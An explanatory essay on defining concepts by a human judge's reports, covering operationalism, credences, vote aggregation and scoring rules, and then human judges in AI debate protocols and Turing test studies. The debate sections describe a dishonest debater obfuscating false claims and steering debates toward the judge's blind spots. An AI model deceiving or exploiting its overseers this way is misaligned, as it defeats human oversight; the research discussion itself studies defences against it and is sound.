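# Defining a concept by a human judge's probability estimates, and the limits of such definitions

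## What is a definition by a judge's report?

In a definition by report, something falls under a concept if and only if a named person reports, or would report, that it does. This avoids the need to find the concept's defining properties, which is useful because many concepts are easier to apply than to define. Most people can recognize an agent or an attempt, for example, but find that each definition they try wrongly includes a thermostat or excludes a baby.

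Suppose Ana watches a forty-second film of a delivery robot going along a pavement. A dog is lying in its way. The robot slows, steers left, passes the dog with half a metre to spare and returns to its original path. A researcher then asks Ana, "Is the robot trying to avoid the dog?" and she says yes.

Ana is the judge, the real or hypothetical person whose answers go into the definition. Her report is the answer she gives to a fixed question about a case, in this example "yes". The wording on the card is part of the procedure. "Did the robot miss the dog?" is a different question, and Ana could answer yes to it in a case involving a runaway pram.

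The researcher could also have asked Ana for her credence, which is her degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. She might put it at 0.8. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, sorts accounts of what such a number means into epistemic approaches, which start from relations among states of belief, and decision-theoretic ones, which start from preference and choice. The mathematician Roger Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, prefers a test by choice. John is offered one of two tickets. The first pays $10,000 if France wins the World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the second pays the same amounts for the USA. If he takes the French ticket, his degree of belief in a French win is at least as great as in an American one. Applying this test to Ana raises a problem even before any question of how to turn answers into probabilities. The tournament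 settles John's ticket, but it is not obvious what would settle a ticket on whether a robot was trying.

The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. For example, the extension of "prime number below ten" is 2, 3, 5 and 7. Under a definition by report, the extension is the set of cases to which the judge says yes, or would say yes if asked. The "would" matters because Ana will never see most of the world's robots. An operational definition fixes a concept by the procedure for measuring or applying it, as when a cook counts a cake as done if a skewer comes out clean. A definition by report is an operational definition whose procedure is to ask somebody.

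### Three uses of one sentence

People can have quite different reasons for asserting "x is trying to avoid something if and only if Ana would say so".

An experimenter may mean the definition as a claim about measurement. In that case, there is a fact about whether the robot was trying, and Ana's answer measures it, as a thermometer measures temperature. Ana is good at spotting such facts but can be wrong, so strictly the experimenter should write "nearly always" instead of "if and only if".

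A town council may use a judge's report as a stipulated definition. Suppose the council wants a yearly count of the times robots tried to avoid animals, and needs the same rule for every film. It appoints Ana as the judge, and whatever she reports is treated as correct for this count.

A philosopher may mean such a definition as a constitutive claim, one about what being C consists in. On this use, the robot's trying consists only in the fact that Ana would say it was trying.

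Suppose the manufacturer then publishes the robot's log, which shows that the obstacle sensor was off that morning. The robot left its line because its stored route bends around a drain cover, where the dog happened to be lying. The experimenter concludes that Ana was wrong. The council keeps the event in its count, but now has a reason to ask whether next year's rule should let Ana see the logs. The log causes the most trouble for the philosopher. She can insist that the robot was trying to avoid a dog it could not detect, which is hard to believe, or she can amend her claim to what Ana would say if she knew about the sensor. The amendment is sensible, but it makes the claim depend less on Ana and more on the list of things she has to know first.

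Objections to the sentence therefore need sorting by use.

| Objection | As a measurement | As a stipulation | As a constitutive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana got this robot wrong | Applies; the issue is how often she does | Does not apply, though the rule may serve its purpose badly | Applies as a counterexample, unless the claim already covers what Ana did not know |
| That is not what "trying" means | Does not apply; nobody offered a meaning | Does not apply until someone reads the ordinary meaning back into the results | Applies in full |
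| Ana needs the concept of trying before she can answer | Harmless | Harmless | Threatens a circle |
| Why Ana and not somebody else? | Her record | Convenience, or the council's authority | Hard to answer |

Reading the ordinary meaning back into a stipulated term is an easy mistake. The council stipulates its definition, counts 212 cases, and then announces that robots tried to avoid 212 animals last year. Residents will take that as a fact about robots, but the count only shows how Ana judged 212 films. It is evidence about the robots only to the extent that there is reason to trust her judgement, and the stipulation gives no such reason. The constitutive claim concerns what philosophers call judgement-dependent concepts, where people's judgements under suitable conditions fix the concept's extension rather than merely track it. An example about one film isn't enough to settle whether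 "trying" is such a concept.

### Bridgman's operationalism

The best-known statement of the idea that a procedure can fix a concept comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, who studied very high pressures at Harvard, reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to establish new measures to know what he had achieved. Einstein's special theory of relativity also shocked him. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either are simultaneous or are not, and Einstein showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) thought that physicists could have foreseen this by asking how anyone finds out whether two events are simultaneous.

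Bridgman therefore held that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." Someone who can tell the length of any object knows what length is, and a physicist needs nothing more. Newton's absolute time, which flows without regard to anything external, has no such set of operations, because every way of measuring time compares one process with another. Bridgman concluded that absolute time is meaningless, which is a stronger claim than saying that it does not exist.

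Length is his main example. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it end over end and counts, taking precautions about the rod's temperature and, if the length is vertical, its sagging. One can measure a moving street car the same way if it is slow enough to board with the rod. For very fast bodies, Einstein used another procedure. Synchronised clocks stand all over the plane, with an observer at each, and the two observers at the ends of the body at a given moment measure the distance between their positions. The two procedures agree for a body at rest. As the body speeds up, the length found by Einstein's procedure changes, while the length that a passenger finds with the rod stays the same within experimental error.

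Measuring large distances also requires different operations. A surveyor measures one base line with a tape and calculates other distances from angles, assuming that light travels in straight lines and that its geometry is Euclidean. Astronomers infer the distances of remote stars from evidence such as the relation between brightness and spectral type. Bridgman concluded that a star's distance in light years and a goal post's distance in metres are different kinds of thing. He held that each set of operations defines a separate concept, which strictly should have its own name. Physicists may keep the single word "length" because the procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be carried out, and he considered this convenient but risky.

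It is unclear whether Bridgman would have accepted "ask Ana" as an operation. He allowed mental operations from the start. For mathematical continuity, for example, the operations are the mental steps by which one determines whether a set of magnitudes is continuous. The physicist Henry Margenau, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that operationalism is trivial if operations include whatever goes on in somebody's head, and too narrow if they include only laboratory procedures. Bridgman also held that the checking and judging in science are private, and he refused to treat another person's report of an operation as equivalent to performing it himself. Many psychologists, by contrast, took up operationalism because they thought operations were public. Definitions by report descend more from the psychologists' version than from Bridgman's.

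### One concept for each judge

Ben watches the same film and says no. If "ask Ana" and "ask Ben" are two procedures, and each procedure is its own concept, then his answer doesn't contradict Ana's, even though they seem to disagree about the robot. Ana is talking about trying-by-Ana and Ben about trying-by-Ben, so both are right. Similarly, two people don't contradict each other if one calls a suitcase heavy and the other denies that it is large.

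The psychologist Christopher Green, in *Operationism again*, traces the argument to L. J. Russell's 1928 review of Bridgman's book. If measuring with a ruler and measuring by triangulation define two concepts of length, then so do measurements with two rulers, by two people, or even by one person using the same ruler at two times. Green considers this objection decisive. The last case is the most damaging for a definition by report. Suppose Ana sees the film again on Friday and says no. She would say she had changed her mind, or perhaps corrected a mistake. On the strict reading she has done neither, because her Monday and Friday reports define different concepts.

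Bridgman had noticed that concepts would multiply and accepted this, but others objected. R. B. Lindsay's *A critique of operationalism in physics* (1937) attacked the view that the pressure of a gas means nothing until somebody describes how to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lindsay complained that isolating concepts in this way defeats the purpose of physics, which is to describe experience with as few concepts as possible. The philosopher Carl Hempel later added that the proliferation would never end. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, argued that if a method defines its concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it works. If Ana's reports define trying, then nobody can sensibly ask whether she is a good judge of it.

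How much this matters depends on how the definition is used. The experimenter can ignore it, treating Ana and Ben as two instruments with different readings, at least one of which is off. The council can nearly ignore it too, because it chose Ana as the judge and Ben's answer doesn't count, although the two can still disagree about whether the council chose well. The problem applies fully to the constitutive claim. Its defender will probably want to replace Ana with a group, such as all competent speakers who have seen the log, so that Ana and Ben can disagree about what the group would say. That restores their disagreement only where the group would give one answer, and someone still has to say who is competent without relying on the concept at issue.

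Another way out is to appeal to agreement between procedures, which was Bridgman's own reason for keeping one word for them. If Ana and Ben watch two hundred films and agree on nearly all of them, we could treat them as judges of one thing. Green replies that if there is no concept apart from the procedures, there is nothing for them to converge on. In his example, a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly may both read 37, but nobody concludes that they measure the same quantity. Two hundred matching answers, unlike his single match, would not be a coincidence. Long agreement is good evidence that Ana and Ben are responding to something in common, but much weaker evidence that they are responding to trying, because both might say yes whenever a thing on wheels turns sharply near an animal.

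### Constraining a concept without exhausting it

The better reply is to drop the claim that a concept is "synonymous" with a set of operations. B. F. Skinner, who as a behaviourist was sympathetic to operational definitions, wrote that Bridgman's formula "cannot be taken literally", in a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page for *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the standard metre in Paris. If the whole world agreed to define length by that bar, the agreement would constrain how people use the word but would not come near to covering all that they mean by it. The psychologist Edward Tolman treated hunger in his experiments as time since the last feeding, but never denied that hunger is also a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest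 reads such definitions as a scientist's partial and temporary specification of which evidence will count.

On this reading, Ana's reports fix part of the use of "trying", and the rest of its use can count against them. Cooke tests a technical term by asking which sentences that do not contain the term a speaker accepts by using it. Someone who says the robot was trying to avoid the dog ought to accept that it would have gone straight on if the pavement had been clear, and swung wider for a bigger dog. Both claims are testable. If the robot drives the same curve past an empty drain, that is evidence against Ana's report, and Ben has grounds to disagree with her.

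The reply works, but it does not defend the constitutive claim that trying consists in Ana's answer. Once the rest of the concept can count against her answer, the answer becomes a measurement of trying, or a stipulation that its users expect to revise.

Another difficulty, close to the one that worried Bridgman most, is that Ana learned the word "trying" from people and animals, and a delivery robot may be too different from them for the word to keep its meaning. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had the same problem with temperature in the eighteenth century. Mercury boiled away and glass melted in his kilns, so he built a new scale based on the shrinkage of clay pieces, starting at red heat. He later linked it to Fahrenheit degrees through the expansion of silver, and it gave 21,877°F for his air furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright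 red heat, while Wedgwood's figures put its melting point four and a half times higher than red heat. Daniell could make this objection without a better thermometer because ordinary knowledge about fires and crucibles applied at both familiar and kiln temperatures. Ana's verdicts on robots need similar links if "trying" is to mean the same for robots as it does for dogs, and the test with the empty drain is one of them.

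### Why anyone would define a concept this way

Given these problems, we need fairly strong reasons to ask a judge at all. One reason is that the concept is hard to analyse. If the council had a good definition of trying in terms of sensors and route plans, it would check the logs instead of asking Ana. Another is that competent speakers can recognise cases of the concept even though they cannot state a rule for it.

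A judge may lack that recognition. At a meeting in 1996, Cooke asked Didier Dubois, a researcher on uncertainty, how many legs a squizzel has. Dubois asked what a squizzel was, and Cooke told him to answer using his own idea of one. Any number would have been a report, and a definition could have rested on it, but the report would have carried no information because nobody has learned to tell squizzels from anything else. People have learned to tell "trying" from other things, but for newer or more technical words it is often unclear how well they have learned to do this.

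The remaining reason is that a decision cannot wait. The council has to publish a number this year, and philosophers will not have settled what agency is by then. A rule that names a judge at least gives an answer for every film, and everybody can see where the answer came from. If the decision could wait, it would often be wiser to leave the concept undefined.

None of these reasons shows that a particular judge is any good. Cooke calls it foolhardy to use subjective assessments of uncertainty without checking how well the people who give them perform. His group at Delft, which has done more than 10,000 elicitations from experts, scores each expert on "seed" questions, whose true answers the analysts can obtain. It is hard to say what a seed question for "trying" would be. The nearest thing may be a film of a robot that a person is steering by remote control. One can ask the driver whether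 he was trying to avoid the dog, though his answer would also be a report.

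## How does a judge's answer become a probability?

Suppose, as before, that Ana says yes about the robot on Monday and no about the same film on Friday. Since she has no single answer, definitions based on what she would say usually use a probability distribution over her possible answers. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes a judge as a function H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions she could be asked, Y is the set of answers she could give, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. The film and the wording on the card together make up one member of X, for which the function might return 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no".

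The answers can also be numbers. If the card asks for Ana's credence, Y is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, and she might write 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.7 with probability 0.4. Here 0.8 is her stated credence about the robot, and 0.6 is the probability that she writes 0.8.

Nobody can observe such chances directly. Ana remembers the film, so asking her ten times in a row would mostly test her memory. A researcher could wait a month between askings and assume that Ana hasn't changed, or show her ten films that differ only in the colour of the robot and assume that colour doesn't matter to her. Asking ten people who resemble Ana is easier, but the result describes the group, and Ana may not be typical of it.

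### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

When people talk about "the probability that the robot was trying" in Ana's film, they could mean any of at least four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Number | What it describes | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report probability | The chance that Ana says yes when asked this question about this film | 0.9 | New wording on the card |
| Stated credence | How confident Ana says she is that the robot was trying | 0.8 | Ana learns that the sensor was off |
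| Ben's credence about her report | How confident Ben is that Ana will say yes | 0.6 | Ben sees her answers on other films |
| Degree | How far the robot's behaviour amounts to trying, given all the facts | 0.7 | The robot behaves differently |

A judge's credence can differ greatly from her report probability, which is the probability that she says yes. Suppose Ana's credence is 0.55 every time she is asked, and she says yes whenever it is above 0.5. Her report probability is then 1. Or suppose she always feels certain when she answers, but her view of robots changes with her mood. Her stated credence is then always 0 or 1, while her report probability may be 0.5.

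Ben's number is his credence that Ana will say yes, while Ana's is her credence that the robot was trying. The two are easy to confuse because both are credences. Ben thinks the robot wasn't trying, but he can still be 95% confident that Ana will say yes, because he knows how she talks about machines. If he has already seen her answer sheet, his credence is 0 or 1, even if she could easily have answered differently.

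### Uncertainty and vagueness

The degree needs separate treatment, because it isn't obviously the probability of anything. Suppose John is behind a door and you are half confident that he is tall. Your uncertainty ends when you open the door and see that he is two metres tall. Now suppose instead that he is standing in front of you, next to a tape measure that shows 179 centimetres. You have no relevant uncertainty left, but you might still hesitate to call him tall, because the word is vague and he is a borderline case.

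Both problems arise for robots. Ana may be uncertain whether the obstacle sensor was on. But if the sensor registers the dog and the program then shifts the robot's route by two centimetres, as it does for a leaf, even its designer might not know whether to call that trying.

One reason to distinguish uncertainty from vagueness is that they may combine differently. In theories of "fuzzy" sets, things belong to a set to a degree, and a common rule gives "A and B" the smaller of the two separate degrees. Cooke gives an example where this rule fails for uncertainty. He gets an email from a stranger called Quincy, and believes to degree one half that Quincy is a man and to degree one half that Quincy is a woman. By the rule, his degree of belief that Quincy is both is also one half. Probability theory avoids this because the probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B are related, as well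 as on their separate probabilities. The rule is at least arguable for vagueness, since some people would say that a colour between red and orange is somewhat red and somewhat orange, though others would insist that nothing is both.

Cooke applies his test for technical terms to degrees as well, and asks what else someone has to accept if he says that John is tall to degree 0.7057. Didier Dubois, whom Cooke had asked about the squizzel, later offered an answer based on choices, in which a person ranks actions roughly by their best or worst outcome. Cooke points out an odd consequence. If you prefer $100 to a coin toss that either wins or loses you a million dollars, you should also prefer $100 to a toss that pays a million on heads and $99 on tails. He allows that people may reasonably choose like this in some contexts, but it would be a strange general policy.

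We could also define the degree by a survey, so that John is tall to degree 0.7 if 70% of competent speakers who can see him and the tape measure would call him tall. This definition at least has testable consequences, but it turns the degree into a report probability, the chance that a randomly chosen speaker says yes. The rule about the smaller degree then fails too, because the share of speakers who would call John "tall and not tall" doesn't follow from the shares who would call him "tall" and "not tall".

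A figure of 0.5 can come from uncertainty about the facts or from a borderline case, and the council's remedy depends on which it is. If ten judges split five to five before they have seen the robot's log, showing them the log may end the disagreement. If they still split after reading it, more data of that kind won't help, and the council should probably rewrite the question. It would therefore be sensible to ask judges separately how sure they are of the facts and how clear a case they think it is.

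### From a number to a yes or no

An extension is a set, so each film must be either in or out. With one judge, the simplest way to decide from a number is to set a threshold. The council could count a film if Ana's report probability is at least 0.75, or it could apply the same threshold to her stated credence. It could save her time by counting a film whenever Ben is at least 75% confident that she would say yes. Or it could count films in which the robot tries to a degree of at least 0.75, which draws a sharp line through the borderline cases. With the numbers in the table, the film counts under the rules that use Ana's report probability or her stated credence, but not under the other two. The council could also ask Ana once and accept her answer, in which case the film has a 90% chance of being counted.

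If there are several judges, we must also choose whether to count votes or average their credences. Suppose ten judges watch the film, and six state a credence of 0.55 that the robot was trying while four state 0.10. Six of the ten credences are above one half, so by majority vote the robot was trying. The mean is (6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.37, so if we require a mean above one half, it wasn't. The results are reversed if six judges state 0.49 and four state 0.95, because the majority is then below one half but the mean is 0.67.

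"The probability that a judge says yes" is also ambiguous here. If each of the original ten says yes whenever her credence is above one half, a randomly chosen judge says yes with probability 0.6. If each instead says yes with probability equal to her credence, that probability is 0.37. Anyone who collects only yes-or-no answers has to know or guess how the judges turn their credences into answers.

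Neither rule is better for every purpose. The mean reflects how confident the judges are, which seems right if the four doubters have noticed something that the six missed. But it also gives judges a reason to exaggerate, because if the four doubters all write 0 instead of 0.10, the mean falls from 0.37 to 0.33, while the majority stays the same. The majority can change when a judge near 0.5 shifts slightly. If one of the six moves from 0.55 to 0.45, the vote is tied, although the mean only falls from 0.37 to 0.36.

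Cooke's group at Delft uses a weighted average that gives more weight to experts who did better on the seed questions. If each of the four doubters had twice the weight of each other member, the mean would be 0.29. Cooke contrasts this method with one in which the combined distribution should represent the spread of expert views and the analyst helps choose the weights. Seed questions are hard to find for a concept like trying, so the council has little basis for weighting its members unequally.

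Thresholds and majority votes can also lead to accepting two claims but rejecting their combination. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the robot was trying to avoid the dog and 0.8 to the claim that it was trying to save time, and she treats these as independent. With a threshold of 0.75, she accepts each claim but rejects their combination, which has a probability of 0.64. Majority votes can have the same result even when every judge is certain. If Ana accepts both claims, Ben accepts only the one about the dog and a third judge accepts only the one about time, each claim wins two to one but the combination loses two to one. Averaging the judges' probabilities avoids this if the council keeps the result as a probability, because the mean of several probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. The problem returns once the council applies a threshold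 to the mean.

### Getting an honest number

So far we have assumed that the credence Ana states is the one she holds. To get a number that reflects what she thinks, people have mostly tried to tie it to something she stands to gain or lose.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the robot was trying and nothing otherwise. Ana names the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell it, and that price in pounds is her credence, so 80p means a credence of 0.8. The method also explains why credences should obey the laws of probability. If Ana names 80p for this ticket and 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the robot wasn't trying, somebody can sell her both for £1.20. She will get back £1 whatever happened, so she is certain to lose 20p. But her price may also reflect how she feels about losing money, so the stakes have to be small.

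Comparison with an urn avoids this. Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja (2018), in *On a Generalized Form of Subjective Probability*, describe the method as comparing how likely an event seems with how likely some result of a standard experiment seems, such as drawing a ball from an urn or spinning a wheel. Ana could choose to win a prize if the robot was trying, or to win the same prize if a red ball is drawn from an urn of 100 balls. The researcher changes the number of red balls until Ana has no preference. If that happens at 80, her credence is 0.8. Because the prize is the same either way, its size shouldn't matter. The statistician Leonard Savage, who devised the ticket test with the football teams, relied on the same idea. As Cooke explains, if John's choices between such tickets meet a few consistency conditions, exactly one probability distribution fits them.

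Real choices don't always meet the conditions. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds exactly 50 of each. Most people prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn when red wins $100, and they still prefer it when black wins. If we infer credences from these choices, their credences in red and in black from the unknown urn are both below one half, although one of the two must be drawn. Bowater and Guzmán-Pantoja conclude that a probability should come with a measure of its strength, meaning roughly how well the number represents a person's uncertainty. Such a measure would be useful for Ana too, since she might say 0.5 about a familiar robot after long thought and 0.5 about a strange machine because she has no idea.

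Under a scoring rule, the judge states a probability directly and earns a score that depends on how close it was to the outcome. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic rule for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose Ana states the probability r, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In one version of the rule, her score is 1 − (o − r)².

To see why honesty is her best policy, let p be her actual credence. She expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is

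p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The judge cannot change p(1 − p), which depends only on her credence p. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when her report r equals p and positive otherwise, so her expected score is highest when she reports her credence. If her credence is 0.8, her expected score is 0.84 for reporting 0.8, 0.80 for reporting 1 and 0.75 for reporting 0.5.

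Squaring the gap between o and r is essential. Suppose the researcher instead paid 1 minus the absolute gap. With a credence of 0.8, Ana would expect to receive 0.68 by stating 0.8 and 0.80 by stating 1. She would do best by stating 1, as would anyone whose credence was above one half.

All these methods assume that somebody can check the outcome in order to pay out on de Finetti's ticket, hand over the prize in the urn game or fill in o in the scoring rule. As with Cooke's tickets, it is unclear who could do this for "the robot was trying". The researcher might let a panel decide and score Ana against its majority vote. But then Ana does best by stating her credence that the panel will say yes, even if she thinks the panel is wrong. The researcher wanted her credence about the robot but gets her prediction of the panel's answer, which is the kind of number that Ben had about her. The problem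 is worse if Ana's own later report settles the outcome, since she can then earn a perfect score by writing 1 and saying yes. A later section discusses this case.

### The judge as an oracle in AI debate

Research on AI debate uses human judges in much this way, with explicit assumptions about them. In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. For example, one system says how many primes there are below some enormous number. Its opponent says which half of the range contains a mistake, and they keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For their theoretical results, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm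 that labels each statement true or false. They left it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the judge's answers to vary. It treats human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers any question in one step. Each answer is an independent random variable that is either 0 or 1, so every question has a report probability, the probability that the oracle answers 1. A query from the program that decides the debate represents asking human raters, while a query from a debater represents the debater using what it learned in training to predict what a human would say.

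In their example, an AI system (the proposer) reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, and its opponent (the challenger) objects. The proposer has to state how likely a human is to say that the study has a clear flaw, and it states 3/4. The question then goes to human raters. If the fraction who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, the proposer wins. Otherwise, the challenger wins. The proposer would therefore lose if every rater agreed with it about the flaw, because it predicted that only about three quarters of them would.

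The theorem assumes that the answers are independent. Nobody can get many independent answers to one question from Ana, so in practice the raters have to be different people. The theorem then treats a report probability of 0.6 the same whether each rater wavers between yes and no, or six raters in ten always say yes and the other four always say no.

The 2023 theorem also requires that small errors in the answers cause only a small error in the final result. A plan that succeeds only if 1,000 judgements all come out yes will always succeed if each yes is certain, but only 37% of the time if each yes has a probability of 0.999. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras rule out such cases by requiring the computation to be "K-Lipschitz", which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. If K doesn't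 grow with the length of the computation, neither does the number of human judgements needed to check it. Even with K = 1, though, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and the result is best read as a claim about how the number of judgements grows.

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. For example, both may know that a large number isn't prime without knowing where its factors are. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore have one system, the prover, break a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only give probabilities for them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high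 or too low. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim a human can judge directly.

The last round works like one of de Finetti's bets. Suppose the estimator outputs 0.7 and the prover claims this is too low. The prover gains 0.3 if the human says yes and loses 0.7 if the human says no, as if it had paid 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if the human says yes. If 0.7 was a fair price, the prover's expected gain is zero. The bet can be settled because it is on the human's answer. In this model the oracle gives one fixed answer to each question, so the 0.7 is like Ben's credence about what Ana will say, not a report probability.

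The requirement about small errors is now called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being flipped whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being flipped. Suppose a conclusion holds if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. Here ρ is 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the contrasting case of 50 supporting papers out of 99, where a single bad paper reverses the result. If each of the 50 has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, exactly one paper is always wrong, which makes the conclusion always wrong.

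Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. They need stability only so that an honest prover can win. Without it, the protocol tends to reject the prover's argument, so it rejects some correct arguments, including ones that depend precisely on every step, as mathematical proofs do. Their guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Li and colleagues give a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question, and prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better.

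### Whether the oracle is right

None of these theorems implies that the judge is right. In the 2023 paper, the correct answer to the main question is by definition the one that a long computation would reach using the oracle's answers. If nearly all raters overlook a flaw because nobody taught them to look for it, an honest proposer has to predict that they will overlook it, and the review will include the studies with that flaw. In the terms we used for the council, the judge's report is a stipulation in these theorems, but someone who wants to know whether caffeine helps students needs a measurement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that human judgement is fallible, and leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

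More raters would not solve this. Irving distinguishes noise, which we can average out by sampling more, from systematic error, which we can avoid only by asking different questions. If 10,000 raters share a blind spot, their answers give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind. Splitting a question into parts may not help either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of the parts will themselves be judgements on which experts disagree, such as how relevant a given experiment is. Splitting is still useful if the parts are easier to judge correctly than the whole, but that remains an open question for the research tasks the paper considers.

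Irving suggests assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and letting the challenger rewrite up to that fraction of her answers. A claim then survives only if its argument still works after the worst such changes. However, the judge's error rate depends on which questions she is asked. Ana might be right about 99% of the robots she meets on her street, but a debater who gains from her mistakes will steer the debate towards the other 1%.

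It is also hard to find out how large the fraction is. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could check it when many of the questions have no true answers to compare with the judge's. One reply was that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and time gives more accurate answers, which can serve as a partial check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the human the verifier and allows for her mistakes, but its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each application. Researchers could estimate the first rate for claims about caffeine by repeating some of the studies. For claims about trying, they would first have to agree on what makes such a claim false, and the best evidence may be something like the robot's path past an empty drain.

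## Where are events already defined by what people will say?

People who have to settle a bet or a contract often can't wait for agreement on what would make a claim false, so they name judges, choose a question and a rule for counting the answers, and define the event by the result. The best-known example is a game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

### The Turing test

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that if its meaning depended on how people commonly use the words, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the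 new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play this game so well that, after five minutes, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification". An interrogator can be wrong about which witness is the machine, but how well the machine does in the game depends only on the interrogators' verdicts. A program that did well would still have done well if somebody later found that it worked by a trick.

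Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is a forecast of what people will say, so a Gallup poll would be a reasonable way to check it. He didn't offer it as a test of whether machines think, a question he considered too meaningless to discuss.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 users of Prolific, a site for paid online studies. In each round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose the one she thought was human. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained. The language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 played both with and without instructions to adopt the persona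 of a shy nineteen-year-old who likes video games and uses slang. The baselines were an older language model, GPT-4o, and a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, ELIZA. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific users | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
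| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Whether a system passed depends on the rule. Under Turing's 70% figure, a system passes if interrogators choose it as the human in at least 30% of games. With both groups combined, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 met this rule even without the persona, and among Prolific users ELIZA missed it by only three percentage points. Jones and Bergen used a stricter rule, under which a system passes unless interrogators choose it significantly less than half the time. Only the two systems with the persona met this rule in both groups. If interrogators must choose the system significantly more than half the time in both groups, only GPT-4.5 with the persona passes.

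A criterion of no significant difference is easier to meet in a small experiment. In a Finnish study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones was 0.03, close to the 0 expected from guessing, so the model met the preregistered criterion. But with 36 games the margin of error is about ±0.3, so the judges may have been considerably better than chance.

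### A bet on the Turing test

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a $20,000 bet with much more demanding rules. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives Kapor's prediction as "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test." *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, under which a computer has until the end of 2029. Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person who holds a middle position form a committee. The committee picks three judges, and three human "foils" who compete with the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours.

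The judges then say whether each candidate is human or a machine, and rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of two of the foils. If all three judges call every candidate human but rank the computer last, it meets the first requirement but not the second.

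Each test session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't fix how many of them the computer has to pass. This could decide the bet. Suppose a computer has a 0.3 chance of convincing each judge, and that all the verdicts are independent. Ignoring the ranking, its chance of convincing at least two judges in one trial is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

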